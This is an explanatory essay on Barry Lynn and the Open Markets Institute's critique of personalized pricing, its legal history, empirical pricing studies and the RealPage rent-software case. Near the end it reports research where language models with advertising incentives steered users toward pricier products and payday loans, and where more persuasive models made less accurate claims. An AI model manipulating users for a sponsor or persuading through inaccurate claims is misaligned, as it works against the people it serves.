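# Barry Lynn and the Open Markets Institute on algorithmic pricing, surveillance and AI-enabled manipulation

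## What does Barry Lynn object to in personalized pricing?

Barry C. Lynn is an American journalist who founded and runs the Open Markets Institute (Open Markets), a Washington think tank that campaigns against monopoly. He grew up in Miami, reported from Latin America and then edited the magazine *Global Business*. *Big Tech Is About to Spend a Ton of Money*, a profile in Washingtonian magazine (Mullins, 2019), traces his interest in corporate concentration to the 1999 earthquake in Taiwan, which halted computer plants in Texas and California because they depended on semiconductors from a single town. In 2010 Lynn started a program on monopoly at New America, a center-left think tank. According to Mullins, Lynn praised a $2.7 billion European penalty against Google in the summer of 2017. Google's Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of New America, then complained to its president, and Lynn soon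 lost his job. Mullins's account of these events relies heavily on Lynn and his colleagues, and New America denied that Google had forced him out. The team relaunched as an independent institute the day after the split became public. Lina Khan, an early member of Lynn's staff, later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law.

Lynn argues that a gatekeeper, a corporation that others must go through to reach customers, readers or suppliers, should not be free to set different prices or terms for each person. Unlike most critics of personalized pricing, he worries about sellers and publishers as often as about shoppers.

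### The kinds of pricing

Complaints about algorithms and prices tend to conflate several practices. Algorithmic pricing is the umbrella term for using software to set or recommend a price, as when an online shop's program marks down a kettle overnight to match a rival. Dynamic pricing changes with supply, demand or time, but everyone faces the same price at a given moment. Personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, uses data about a person to set the price that person sees. Groundwork Collaborative's *Shoppers' Bill of Rights* (2026) gives examples of both dynamic and personalized pricing in a single sentence about ride fares that jump when it starts to pour or when the rider's phone is about to die. A rain surcharge is dynamic if it applies to every rider on the street, while a surcharge for a dying battery, if a company really levies one, is personalized because a nearby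 rider with a full battery would pay less.

Economists call the extreme case of personalized pricing first-degree price discrimination. The seller charges each buyer their full willingness to pay, which is the highest price at which they would still buy. The Sling, a site on competition policy, illustrates personalized pricing with a grocer selling a dozen eggs. To add some invented numbers, suppose three shoppers would pay at most $4, $5 and $7. If the grocer charges everyone $4, the second shopper comes out $1 ahead and the third $3 ahead. That $4 total is the consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. A grocer who knew all three limits could charge each shopper their maximum and keep the whole surplus, though real sellers can only guess at the limits.

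Algorithmic price-fixing is a different offense from personalized pricing, in which one seller charges different people different prices. In price-fixing, rivals coordinate through shared software or data, which makes their prices too alike. *Corporations Keep Finding New Ways to Gouge Us* (Owens 2026) describes a class action filed in California in June 2026, in which drivers allege that a pricing tool called Kalibrate helped more than 1,700 gas stations coordinate prices, adding as much as 30 cents a gallon in some markets. A market could suffer from both price-fixing and personalized pricing, but evidence of one does little to prove the other.

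### Power, knowledge and no duty of equal treatment

Lynn set out his case most fully in *The Nature of the Threats Posed by Platform Monopolists*, his 2019 testimony to an Ohio Senate committee, and *Autocracy, Automatic?*, his May 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The title page of the second misprints the year as 2022. In both, he criticizes Google, Facebook and Amazon.

Lynn's argument begins with Amazon's control over sellers' access to customers. His Harper's essay *The Big Tech Extortion Racket* (2020) cites figures showing that 66 percent of online shoppers start their search on Amazon, so an independent seller of lamps has few other places to find customers. Amazon also watches everyone who uses its site, learning buyers' habits and sellers' business models, and no law requires it to treat them alike. Lynn calls that missing requirement a "license to discriminate", and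 it is central to his argument. The railroads of the 1870s also controlled access to markets and knew a fair amount about their customers, and by Lynn's account Congress dealt with them by taking away the license.

A corporation in this position can charge each user as much as that user can bear. Railroad men spoke of charging "what the market will bear", but Lynn says they were really charging what the individual customer could afford to pay at that moment, and he calls this extortion. In the lamp seller's case, the platform can see a good Christmas in the sales figures and could raise that seller's fees in January. Lynn's colleague Phillip Longman writes in *Why do Companies Want Your Data?* that egregious price discrimination works poorly when customers can easily go elsewhere. Lynn's argument therefore applies much more to a gatekeeper than to a shop with a competitor nearby.

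Apart from the financial harm, Lynn thinks a gatekeeper can punish its critics, and his main example is the magazine Wired. In 2018 its editor, Nicholas Thompson, published a feature on Facebook. Lynn calls it very positive overall, but in it Thompson described publishers as sharecroppers on Facebook's farm. Thompson later reported that Wired's traffic from Facebook then fell by 90 percent and stayed there for four weeks. Facebook blamed an advertisement that its system had wrongly classed as engagement bait, and traffic recovered once it fixed the error. Lynn told the Ohio senators to infer that Facebook had retaliated. He offered no evidence of intent, and Thompson's own account includes Facebook's explanation. Still, the episode shows that a publisher can lose most of an important source of readers for a month and be able to do little except protest, and that weaker point may be all Lynn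 needs.

The last power is to decide which businesses survive. Lynn draws on the historian Richard White, who wrote that the railroads could decide who succeeded in business and who failed by manipulating rates. A rebate to one shipper penalizes the shipper next door, even if neither pays a high rate by any outside standard.

### Why he calls it a question of liberty

That last example shows why Lynn does not measure the harm by price levels. In his view, a gatekeeper that gave most people discounts would still hold arbitrary power over them, because it could withdraw the discount from anyone at any time, and people who know this behave accordingly. He quotes Woodrow Wilson's 1913 remark that some of the biggest men in American commerce were "afraid of somebody". Lynn sees the same fear in companies as large as Procter & Gamble, which depend on the platforms to reach their customers. He compares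 it to the way American corporations watch their words to keep access to China.

By liberty, Lynn mostly means the freedom to sell, publish and speak without first having to please an intermediary. He likes to quote John Sherman, the senator behind the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, who spoke of every man's right to transport what he produces "on equal terms and conditions". Lynn objects that antitrust thinkers of the past forty years have treated people as consumers and considered only whether they pay less.

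Lynn's second political argument concerns shoppers directly. "Without public prices, we can't really function as a public," he told the Ohio committee. A posted price is public information. If a town's only pharmacy doubles the price of insulin, everyone in town can see the increase, discuss it and complain to the same official. But if each customer sees a different price, no one can tell whether a neighbor has been cheated or favored, so customers never develop a shared grievance.

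Lynn suggests that personalized prices make it harder for people to organize, but he gives no example of this happening. Airline fares give some reason for doubt. Two people in the same row have rarely paid the same fare, yet passengers complain about fares constantly and politicians hear them. However, anyone who searches can see the fares on a given route. Lynn has in mind a price that only one person ever sees, which would be harder to organize around.

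### The history he relies on

Lynn presents all this as a return to old law, centrally common carriage, the rule that a provider of an essential service must serve everyone on equal terms. He traces the rule back thousands of years, to the duties of ferry owners and bridge operators. He also cites seventeenth-century England, where the crown sold its friends monopolies over beer, salt and playing cards, and Parliament responded with the Statute of Monopolies of 1624. Later in that century, legal writers held that the owner of an essential service must keep it in good order and collect "but a reasonable toll".

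The American part of Lynn's account centers on the railroads and on Arthur Hadley, a Yale professor whose 1885 book on railroad transportation, Lynn says, helped guide Congress. Hadley called discrimination between individuals "the most serious evil connected with our present methods of railroad management". He argued that trade can adjust to almost any system of classification, and sometimes even to different rates for different places, but not when two people in like circumstances are treated differently. The favored shipper undersells the other and eventually drives him out. Hadley also observed that most discrimination between individuals favored the strong, and that once special privileges were established, railroad agents granted many of them on no principle at all.

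Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which imposed non-discrimination rules on the railroads. Lynn ranks it above the more famous Sherman Act, which he describes as something of an addendum, aimed at companies such as Standard Oil that had grown huge on preferential freight rates. Congress extended the railroad rules to the telegraph, the telephone and pipelines in 1910. In 1936 it passed the Robinson-Patman Act, which limits when sellers can charge competing business customers different prices for the same goods. The act was aimed mainly at large chain stores that pressed suppliers for terms small shops could not get. Lynn quotes the economist George Stigler, who conceded in 1952 that the law was partly designed to cope with "a real evil".

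Lynn dates the retreat to the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration adopted the view of Robert Bork, a legal scholar who thought antitrust policy should ignore price discrimination. Officials largely stopped enforcing the Robinson-Patman Act, and Lynn attributes much of Walmart's rise to that decision. When the online platforms arrived, nobody applied common carriage to them.

Lynn makes an exception for rates that differ by class or type of service. Americans have traditionally accepted these, he told the Ohio committee, provided that the public approves and audits them. A railroad could charge more to carry furniture than coal, but it could not charge one furniture maker more than another for the same haul. Car insurance works roughly this way in many American states today, with insurers sorting drivers into classes and filing their rates with a state regulator. Lynn therefore objects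 to price differences that are private and individual.

### How well the history holds up

Lynn overstates this record. He told US senators that America and other societies had for centuries "strictly outlawed all first-degree discrimination", but the rules he cites bind gatekeepers: ferrymen, innkeepers, railroads and holders of royal monopolies. English law at times extended the duty to serve to bakers and tailors, which gives his claim a little support. No general rule ever outlawed haggling. Before large city shops adopted fixed price tags in the nineteenth century, shopkeepers routinely sized up each customer and asked for what they thought they could get, as car dealers still do. The Robinson-Patman Act comes closest to a rule for ordinary sellers, but it protects competing businesses rather than shoppers. Even the "reasonable toll" rule limits how much the owner may charge but does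 not by itself require the same toll from everyone.

Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, also disputes Lynn's claim that consumer welfare was never Sherman's main concern. In *Antitrust Populism*, Hovenkamp (2026) argues that low prices and high output were the goals early on. He cites the 1911 Standard Oil decision, in which the Supreme Court listed the power to fix prices first among the evils of monopoly. By his count, the Court has stated consumer-focused goals more than 70 times since. This evidence is a serious problem for Lynn's reading of the Sherman Act, but a smaller one for his argument about pricing, which rests on the Interstate Commerce Act.

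The railroad precedent has its own difficulties. In June 2019 remarks on how Washington used to regulate railroads and airlines, an FTC official warned that a non-discrimination requirement sounds simple but seldom is in practice. Lynn's exception is hard to apply because someone has to decide which differences make a class and which are disguised favoritism. Congress also did not abandon the old rule for railroads entirely. Buck (2025) notes in *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* that common carriage survived the industry's partial deregulation, although regulators have no jurisdiction over rates railroads set by contract.

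The history better supports a narrower claim than the one Lynn made to the Senate. American law has long demanded equal treatment from businesses that people cannot avoid. The question is then whether Amazon or Google is such a business. The history does not similarly support banning personalized prices at every shop, so anyone who wants that ban needs a different argument.

### The charge that he blames monopoly for everything

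The best-known attack on Lynn came in May 2026, when the journalist Jonathan Chait published *The Antitrust Theory of Everything* in The Atlantic. Chait credits Lynn with reshaping how Democrats think about the economy, which he regards as a misfortune. He quotes Lynn's 2020 book *Liberty from All Masters*, which blames monopoly for "just about every ill in our society today", including racism and the rise of the radical right. He also notes that Lynn once warned of Walmart freezing the economy into a rigid crystal, after which Walmart lost market share to Amazon and others without any government intervention. This matters for pricing because the case for permanent regulation is weaker if customers can get around a dominant company within a decade or two. Lynn could fairly answer that much of Walmart's lost business went to Amazon, another gatekeeper.

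Diana Moss of the Progressive Policy Institute, a former head of the American Antitrust Institute, told Chait that Lynn's movement mistakes law enforcement for a tool to fix economic, political and social problems generally; her institute reprinted the passage in *Moss in The Atlantic* (2026). Erik Hovenkamp makes a related academic criticism in *Economics or Populism?* (2026), saying that antimonopolists treat size itself as the problem and favor bright-line rules whatever their economic effects. Lynn's case on pricing is about conduct rather than size, but the criticism of bright-line rules does apply to it, because he would forbid a gatekeeper to personalize prices even where most buyers gained.

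Noah Smith, an economics writer who had argued for stronger antitrust enforcement, discussed Chait's essay in a Noahpinion post, *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*. Smith calls the single-cause view silly. He argues that blaming concentration for racism requires believing that racism has risen, that economic forces caused the rise, and that concentration was the main one, and he doubts each step. He adds that control of a market should produce profits, but grocers and health insurers, two of the movement's favorite targets, earn very thin margins.

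Smith disputes Lynn's claim, quoted by Chait, that "most prices are entirely arbitrary and political in nature". He replies that shoppers buy less when the price tag includes sales tax, and that fish costs more after bad weather at sea. Smith is right, and Lynn's claim also fits poorly with his own account of personalized pricing. A price set at the most a person will pay is not arbitrary, because it follows that person's demand more closely than any posted price could. The railroads Hadley described methodically squeezed some shippers and favored others on a whim, and Lynn tends to describe these two practices as one power. But Smith does not discuss personalized pricing, and a reader could accept everything in his post and still think that Amazon should charge every seller the same fees.

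Open Markets answered Chait twice. In the first reply, *Our response to the article, "The Antitrust Theory of Everything"*, it thanked him for the recognition and said that economists generally agree that government policy helps to shape markets, a much milder claim than the one he had quoted. It then blamed concentrated power and greed for medical bankruptcies, children's lives destroyed by social media and farmers driven off their land, a list about as broad as the one Chait had objected to. Later, in *Barry Lynn Responds to The Atlantic*, Lynn said that Chait had misrepresented much of the institute's work and left out essential facts, and that the magazine had declined to print a letter pointing out the bigger mistakes.

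## How do companies use personal data to set prices and steer people, and who loses?

Lynn assumes that a company can work out roughly what each person would pay. *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study*, a set of staff summaries from the FTC (2025), is the fullest official account of how companies try to do this. In July 2024 the agency ordered eight companies to hand over documents about the pricing and customer-profiling tools they supply to other businesses. The summaries draw on documents from six of them, including Mastercard, McKinsey and the pricing-software firm Revionics.

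### From tracking to a price

Companies start by collecting data. A shop's website can log a visitor's rough location, device and language, how far they scroll, and what they put in the cart and then abandon. Software uses a browser cookie or the email address the shopper gives at checkout to link these records to purchases in the physical store, and sometimes to data from brokers. Often the retailer itself supplies the customer data.

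The company then estimates how much each shopper is willing to pay. It can't observe this directly, so it might use a model to predict how likely a person with a given profile is to buy at each price. Suppose a lamp costs the shop $30, and the model estimates that one shopper has a 60 percent chance of buying at $50 and a 40 percent chance at $70. The expected profit is $12 at the lower price and $16 at the higher, so the shop asks for $70. If a second shopper has the same chance of buying at $50 but only a 20 percent chance at $70, the expected profit at $70 falls to $8, and the shop does better asking that person for $50. These predictions can be based on crude clues. FTC staff suggest that a shopper who picks fast delivery for infant formula might be classed as a rushed parent who cares less about price.

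A seller has to vary the price to learn how demand responds, because sales at $50 are little help in predicting sales at $70. The simplest method is to show different prices to randomly chosen shoppers and count how many buy at each price. The grocery delivery company Instacart acquired software for such experiments when it bought Eversight in 2022.

Finally, the seller chooses what each person sees, with or without changing the listed price. In one FTC example, a pharmacy leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy anyway, and sends discount codes to people who seem to be shopping there less. The list price is the same for everyone, but the regulars pay more. A shop could also keep its prices the same and put the more expensive baby thermometers at the top of a new parent's search results.

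Those examples are hypothetical. The staff found that the six suppliers had at least 250 clients, ranging from grocers to online casinos, and that several suppliers claimed their tools raised revenue by 2 to 5 percent. They did not establish how many clients set prices for individuals. Some of the tools only set prices for whole stores, and some suppliers objected to the suggestion that theirs did more. Ferguson (2025), a Republican commissioner who soon became the agency's chairman, complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the agency had published "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". He was right on this point, because the study is good evidence of what the software can do but weak evidence of how shops use it. Owens (2026), in *Your Data, Their Profit*, went further than the staff, telling a Senate subcommittee that the study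 confirmed companies were already using surveillance pricing in major industries.

### Who pays more when a seller can tell buyers apart

Suppose a seller has no costs and five buyers, who would pay at most $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. If the seller has to charge everyone the same, the most profitable price is $6. Three people buy and the seller makes $18, compared with $16 at either $8 or $4. The consumer surplus is $6, because the first buyer pays $4 less than their maximum and the second pays $2 less.

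Now suppose the seller has data that separate the top two buyers from the rest. It charges those two $8 and everyone else $4. The top two each pay $2 more than before, the $6 buyer pays $2 less, and the $4 buyer gets the product for the first time. If the seller knew every buyer's exact limit, all five would buy at their limits and have no surplus.

| What the seller knows | Sales | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
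|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals (one price, $6) | 3 | $18 | $6 | $24 |
| Who the top two are ($8 and $4) | 4 | $24 | $4 | $28 |
| Everyone's limit | 5 | $30 | $0 | $30 |

Robert Bork argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* that the more a monopolist can discriminate on price, the more likely output is to rise. The example supports his claim. A seller that can charge only one price wastefully turns away people who would have paid more than the product costs to make.

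However, the seller takes all of the gain and more. Even the $4 buyer, whose purchase counts as a success on Bork's measure, pays exactly $4 and ends up no better off than without the product. Lynn objects that Bork treated what was good for the monopolist as good for the public. The example also assumes that buyers cannot go to another seller, which is when Longman thinks price discrimination works best. In Ohio, Lynn called the tailored price "a tool of power", but the example leaves out that use because its seller wants only profit and has no critics to punish.

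Lynn slightly misdescribes Bork's argument. He calls it a defense of first-degree discrimination, but one of the passages he quotes is about getting the maximum return from "each class" of customer. That matches the $8 and $4 case and is closer to the class rates that Lynn accepts under public supervision.

Sellers can also use some kinds of data without hurting anyone. If the seller could identify only the two least keen buyers, it would offer them a lower price and still charge the other three $6. Student discounts work this way, and Longman calls them benign in his Washington Monthly article. He objects to a price inflated for him alone because of what his browsing reveals about his health, habits or ability to pay.

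### Varian's paper and the buyer who catches on

Unlike the five buyers, real buyers can react when a seller sorts them. *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) examines those reactions and when a seller gains by basing today's price on what a customer did last time. Lynn treats the paper as the origin of Google's business model. Hal Varian, the Berkeley economist who co-wrote it, was later Google's chief economist for more than two decades. According to Lynn, Varian was saying that platforms could now use surveillance to exploit "your most personal weaknesses and needs". Varian had described price discrimination as a "ubiquitous phenomenon" as early as 1989, as Hepner (2026) noted in Senate testimony.

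In the basic model, a monopolist with no costs sells to two types of customer, who each visit twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann would pay up to $10 on each visit and Ben up to $6. The best single price is $6, which brings in $24 from four sales, whereas $10 would bring in $20 from two.

If neither customer thinks ahead, the seller can earn more. It charges both $10 on the first visit, and Ann buys while Ben refuses. On the second visit it charges Ann $10 again and offers Ben $6, for a total of $26.

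But Ann may catch on and skip the first purchase. The seller will then take her for someone like Ben and offer her $6 the next time, leaving her $4 ahead. To get her to buy on both visits, the seller has to leave her at least that $4, so it can collect no more than $16 from her. With Ben's $6 that makes $22, less than the $24 it would earn by charging everyone $6. Acquisti and Varian conclude that tracking never pays against sophisticated customers like Ann. In their model, whatever the numbers, revenue from tracking them falls halfway between the revenues from the two single prices, here $20 and $24, so it can never beat the better one.

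Lynn quotes the paper's remark that buying at a high price guarantees the customer a high price in the future, as if it were the paper's finding. In the paper, the remark explains why customers will learn not to buy at high prices, and it opens the section that proves pricing based on purchase history unprofitable. The paper also deals only with purchase history, not personal weaknesses.

The paper's later results give Lynn more support. Tracking is profitable if enough customers fail to think ahead or find it too burdensome to hide. It can also be profitable if the seller uses the data to offer an extra, such as one-click shopping, that keen customers value more than others do. These exceptions resemble today's Amazon more than the basic model does. Deleting a cookie was a reasonable defense in 2001, but it does little for someone who has to log in to buy. Shoppers might hold off on a purchase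 to avoid a higher price later, but they could hardly guess which of the hundreds of pages they had visited was raising the price.

Lynn could also have used the paper against Bork. When Ann and Ben failed to think ahead, the seller's sales fell from four to three. Ann lost her whole $8 surplus, Ben gained nothing and the seller made only $2 more. Acquisti and Varian say that overall welfare declines in this case. Bork claimed only that higher output was likely, but a seller with crude data can reduce output.

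Lynn's main evidence that Google built its business on the paper is that Google hired Varian in 2002. Google makes its money mainly from advertising, whereas the paper is about a shop with returning customers.

### What tests of real prices have found

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint project with the magazine Consumer Reports and the nonprofit newsroom More Perfect Union, gives strong evidence that people see different prices for the same thing. Whether their personal data explain the difference is a separate question. In five sessions in September 2025, volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, filled their carts with the same 18 to 20 items from the same store and sent in screenshots. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 supplied usable data. Almost three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and for those items the highest price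 was on average 13 percent above the lowest. At one Safeway in Seattle, volunteers saw totals of $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93 for the same basket.

On the second claim, the researchers found no evidence that Instacart charged people according to who they were. They compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, for some stores, past use of Instacart, and the differences were small and not statistically significant. This fits Instacart's statement in *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart* that it assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal data. But the test had only 193 volunteers spread over five sessions, so it could have missed a modest link between personal traits and prices, and it did not examine browsing behavior.

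The project's best-known estimate, that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, is also its weakest. It comes from taking 7 percent, the average variation in basket totals, of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends in a year. A family would lose that much only if it got the high prices every week and compared itself with one that always got the low prices. Because the tests were short and randomized, a family would sometimes get the low prices.

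Instacart ended the tests on December 22, 2025, but told Consumer Reports that grocers and food brands could continue testing different promotions and discounts (*Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*). It had earlier told the researchers that brands advertising on the platform "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts. As with the pharmacy, a customer who doesn't get the discount pays a higher price. Instacart has therefore kept the part of its business that comes closest to personalized pricing.

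Owens told senators that Expedia has charged users from expensive cities more for identical hotel rooms, and that Target's app raises a price when it knows the shopper is in the store. Both examples depend on location, a fairly crude kind of personal data. Longman cites a 2017 interview in which an Uber executive described setting fares by what riders would pay, judged partly by how affluent their destination was. But a fare based on the destination alone is the same for everyone making that trip, so it is more like the railroads' different rates for different towns than a price set for one person.

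The best evidence on who loses comes from a pricing experiment at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site whose paying customers are employers. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) showed randomly chosen prices to prospective customers, used machine learning to estimate how demand varied with customers' characteristics, and then tested the resulting personalized prices in the field. Personalization raised expected profit by 19 percent over the best single price. Total consumer surplus fell, although more than 60 percent of customers benefited.

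Those two results are compatible if the losers lose more than the winners gain. If six customers each save $1 and four each pay $3 extra, most people are better off, but customers as a group are $6 worse off. Whether that is a good trade depends on who the four are. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argues that personalized prices in practice look like discounts for price-sensitive people, who often have lower incomes. That is plausible for many products, but poor people sometimes have no choice but to pay more. A parent without a car who needs medicine tonight is one example, and software that sets higher prices for people who are less sensitive to price would charge that parent more.

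Critics of personalized pricing rarely mention that, in the same experiment, moving from the company's existing price to the best single price raised profit by 55 percent before any personalization. Most of the extra profit came from charging everyone more, which required price testing but no individual profiles. The 60 percent who benefited from personalization did so relative to that higher single price, not the company's original one. In simulations for an earlier version of the paper, Dubé and Misra (2017) also found that giving the seller finer data did not steadily reduce consumer surplus, so some limits on data could leave customers no better off. The experiment covered one company selling to businesses, and groceries or insulin may be different. On this evidence, though, a rule against using personal data would still let the company earn most of the extra profit by charging everyone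 more.

### Steering what people read, buy and think

Lynn believes companies use the same methods for more than setting prices. In 2019 he told the Ohio senators that Google and Facebook had designed systems to manipulate "what you read, how you vote, even how you think", and rented them to anyone who would pay, from Procter & Gamble to Vladimir Putin. Much as in pricing, the platform profiles a person, predicts how they will respond and chooses what to show them.

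Lynn's evidence is mostly that advertisers spent $116 billion with Google and $55 billion with Facebook in the year before he spoke. That spending shows that advertisers expect results, but they may not be getting them. In 2023 Lynn himself complained that so few outsiders audit online advertising that people have "no idea how well advertising really works" on any given platform. If he is right, it is hard to be confident that advertising controls how people vote.

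In that testimony, he said little about generative AI beyond warning that its reckless introduction was making these dangers more acute and cutting publishers off from readers and advertisers. His colleague Courtney Radsch, who directs the institute's Center for Journalism & Liberty, makes the case more fully in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026). She argues that people now confide in chatbots and let them draft messages and summarize the news, while the companies behind them look to advertising for income. No law requires a chatbot to act in its user's interest. She expects prediction to turn into "anticipatory persuasion", in which an assistant uses information about someone to change their mind before they ask for anything.

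Her example of OpenAI reportedly running a persuasion test on unknowing Reddit users is doubtful. OpenAI used posts from a Reddit debating forum to test its models, but it showed the models' replies to paid evaluators. It was researchers at the University of Zurich who posted AI-written comments on that forum without telling its members.

Experiments give good support to her broader claim that AI can persuade people, but it is less clear whether AI persuades better when it knows about the individual. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 had 81 percent higher odds than a human opponent of moving the participant toward its side when it had those facts, but it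 did not reliably beat humans without them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger project, found that tailoring mattered far less. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 models and more than 700 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 percent, and instructing it well raised it by up to 27 percent. Personalizing the message added little. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and models became less accurate as they became more persuasive.

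The larger study deserves more weight on tailoring, although both studies used models well behind those of late 2026, and neither followed people through months of conversation with a companion that remembers everything. The larger study suggests that Lynn and Radsch are right to worry about who controls the chatbot but may put too much weight on personal data. A company that trained its assistant to favor one side could persuade many users by giving them all the same arguments. Barring the company from using personal data would not prevent that. Neither would an equal-treatment rule like common carriage, since every user would get the same slanted answer.

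The same may be true of shopping. Owens describes work by researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton, who gave language models advertising incentives and found that the models consistently favored the company over the user, steering people toward more expensive products and even payday loans. An instruction to favor the sponsor could be enough to cause this, even without a profile of the buyer. Owens also reports that Walmart shoppers who use its assistant, Sparky, spend roughly 35 percent more than those who do not. That figure is weaker evidence, because people with more to buy may be more likely to ask for help.

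## Why does Open Markets call RealPage's rent software price-fixing?

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. It estimates that it has at least 80 percent of the US market for such software. RealPage is accused of helping rival landlords raise rents together. This differs from personalized pricing because the software uses data about competing buildings rather than about the renter.

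The Justice Department's amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), gives the most detailed account of how the programs work. RealPage settled before trial without admitting wrongdoing, so the account remains an accusation, though much of it quotes the company's own documents.

### How the software arrives at a rent

Landlords who use RealPage's main program, AI Revenue Management, or its predecessor, YieldStar, send the company new data every night. The data include the rent each tenant pays after discounts, when the lease ends, what renewing tenants agreed to, and how many people have visited or applied. Public listings show little more than the asking rents for vacant apartments. RealPage also collects data from landlords who use its other products, giving it data on more than 16 million apartments in total. The two programs set rents for about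 3 million.

RealPage retrains the models behind AI Revenue Management on the pooled records three or four times a year. Every night, the program forecasts how many apartments of each type a building should be leasing. If the one-bedrooms are leasing too slowly, it recommends a lower rent, and if they are leasing too fast, a higher one. It calculates the size of the change by estimating how many leases the building would gain or lose at each rent, based partly on what happened at competing buildings.

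The program also uses competitors' data more directly, by picking similar buildings nearby and working out the range of rents their tenants pay. It can recommend a rent above that range but not below it. When the range moves up, the program recommends an increase even if the building is filling at the expected pace. Suppose competitors' one-bedrooms rent for $1,600 to $2,000 and a building charges $1,700, a quarter of the way up the range. If the range rises to between $1,680 and $2,100, the building would have to charge $1,785 to stay a quarter of the way up.

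The property manager reviews the recommendation and enters a rent, which the program converts into a price for each apartment and lease length. If too many leases would end in the same month, the program raises the price of leases ending then. It never lowers the price of leases ending in months when few others do. This step can use data on when competitors' leases expire, even if the manager has overridden every recommendation.

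RealPage also made it easier to accept a recommendation than to refuse it. According to the Justice Department, it promoted a setting that accepts recommendations automatically and employed pricing advisors who monitored landlords' compliance. Managers who wanted to refuse had to give a business reason for each type of apartment. Unlike the other two, RealPage's third program, Lease Rent Options, relies mainly on information landlords enter about their competitors.

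### Why a shared adviser can replace a secret meeting

The Sherman Act forbids rivals to agree on prices, but it allows a landlord to read a competitor's advertisement and match the rent. The distinction exists because a landlord who decides alone is always tempted to undercut competitors.

Suppose two landlords own similar buildings on the same street. If both charge $2,000 a month, each rents 90 apartments and takes in $180,000. If one cuts the rent to $1,900, that landlord rents 98 apartments and takes in $186,200, while the other drops to 83 apartments and $166,000. The second landlord then does better by cutting to $1,900 too, and each ends up renting 92 apartments and taking in $174,800. Each landlord takes in $5,200 less than at the start, but tenants pay $100 less a month and the buildings house four more households.

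The landlords could avoid this by meeting in secret and promising to stay at $2,000. They could also hire the same adviser, show the adviser their books and follow the advice. If the adviser tells both to hold at $2,000, and each knows the other is getting similar advice, they don't need to talk to each other. A RealPage vice president said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". In 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC argued in a joint legal brief that the ban on price-fixing applies even when an algorithm only recommends a price.

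The government still has to show an agreement. Each landlord signed a contract with RealPage rather than with other landlords, so the case depends on what the landlords knew about one another. The complaint has good evidence of this. Before licensing the software, landlords asked RealPage whether nearby buildings used it, and a Greystar manager testified that she understood competitors' data went into a common pool. Another landlord said a RealPage product used other subscribers' data to suggest rents, and called this "classic price fixing".

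The evidence that the program itself behaves like a cartel is more mixed. A cartel would choose the rents that earn the most for all its members together. The complaint describes a program that estimates demand for one building at a time, which a landlord could want for competitive reasons. The rent floor and the one-way adjustments are harder to defend, since a landlord competing for tenants would sometimes want to charge less than the local minimum.

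The Justice Department also accused RealPage and the landlords of something slightly different from classic price-fixing. It alleged that the landlords unlawfully shared data and agreed to use software that aligned their pricing, not that they had all agreed on particular rents. Courts treat an agreement among rivals to fix prices as illegal whatever its effects, but they usually weigh the harms and benefits of sharing information. The department argued that no benefit outweighed the harm.

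### The lawsuit and what Open Markets said about it

The federal investigation followed a 2022 ProPublica story on how RealPage helped landlords set rents. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued the company, accusing it of scheming with landlords and monopolizing the market for rent-setting software. Fortune (2024) reported that RealPage called the claims "devoid of merit". Open Markets welcomed the suit the day it was filed, writing in *Open Markets Applauds DOJ Crackdown on Colluding Landlords* that "price fixing is price fixing regardless of the tools used".

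In January 2025 the Justice Department expanded its lawsuit to include six large landlords that together operated more than 1.3 million apartments, and two more states joined the suit. The new evidence included communications between competitors. According to the department, Greystar told Camden about its recent renewal rates and its pricing plans for the next quarter, and gave Willow Bridge the settings it used to accept RealPage's recommendations automatically. These exchanges support the price-fixing label better than anything in the software does, because they show competitors discussing prices directly.

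One of the six, Cortland, settled immediately. Brian Callaci, Open Markets' chief economist, said in *Open Markets Lauds the Justice Department for Ramping Up RealPage Lawsuit* that landlords who fix prices through software break the law just as much as those who meet in "smoke-filled rooms". He predicted that landlords would have to compete again and rents would fall.

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the terms:

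- With narrow exceptions, the software can no longer use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force.
- The models cannot use those data to estimate effects for any area smaller than a state.
- Any limit on price cuts has to apply equally to price increases, and each landlord has to choose its own limits.
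- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

Tara Pincock (2026), policy counsel at Open Markets, conceded in *Can We Please Stop Letting Price-Fixers Off the Hook* that the settlement could help restore competition, but objected that RealPage would pay no fine or restitution. She wrote that three defendants only had to stop doing what they should never have done. She wanted the states to make the companies give up some of their gains.

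Pincock is right that the federal settlement will do little to deter the next software company. But the criminal fines of up to $100 million that she mentions were never available, because the department had brought a civil suit. She also overstates the law when she says that sharing nonpublic information with competitors is simply illegal. All three responses came from the institute or Lynn's colleagues rather than Lynn himself.

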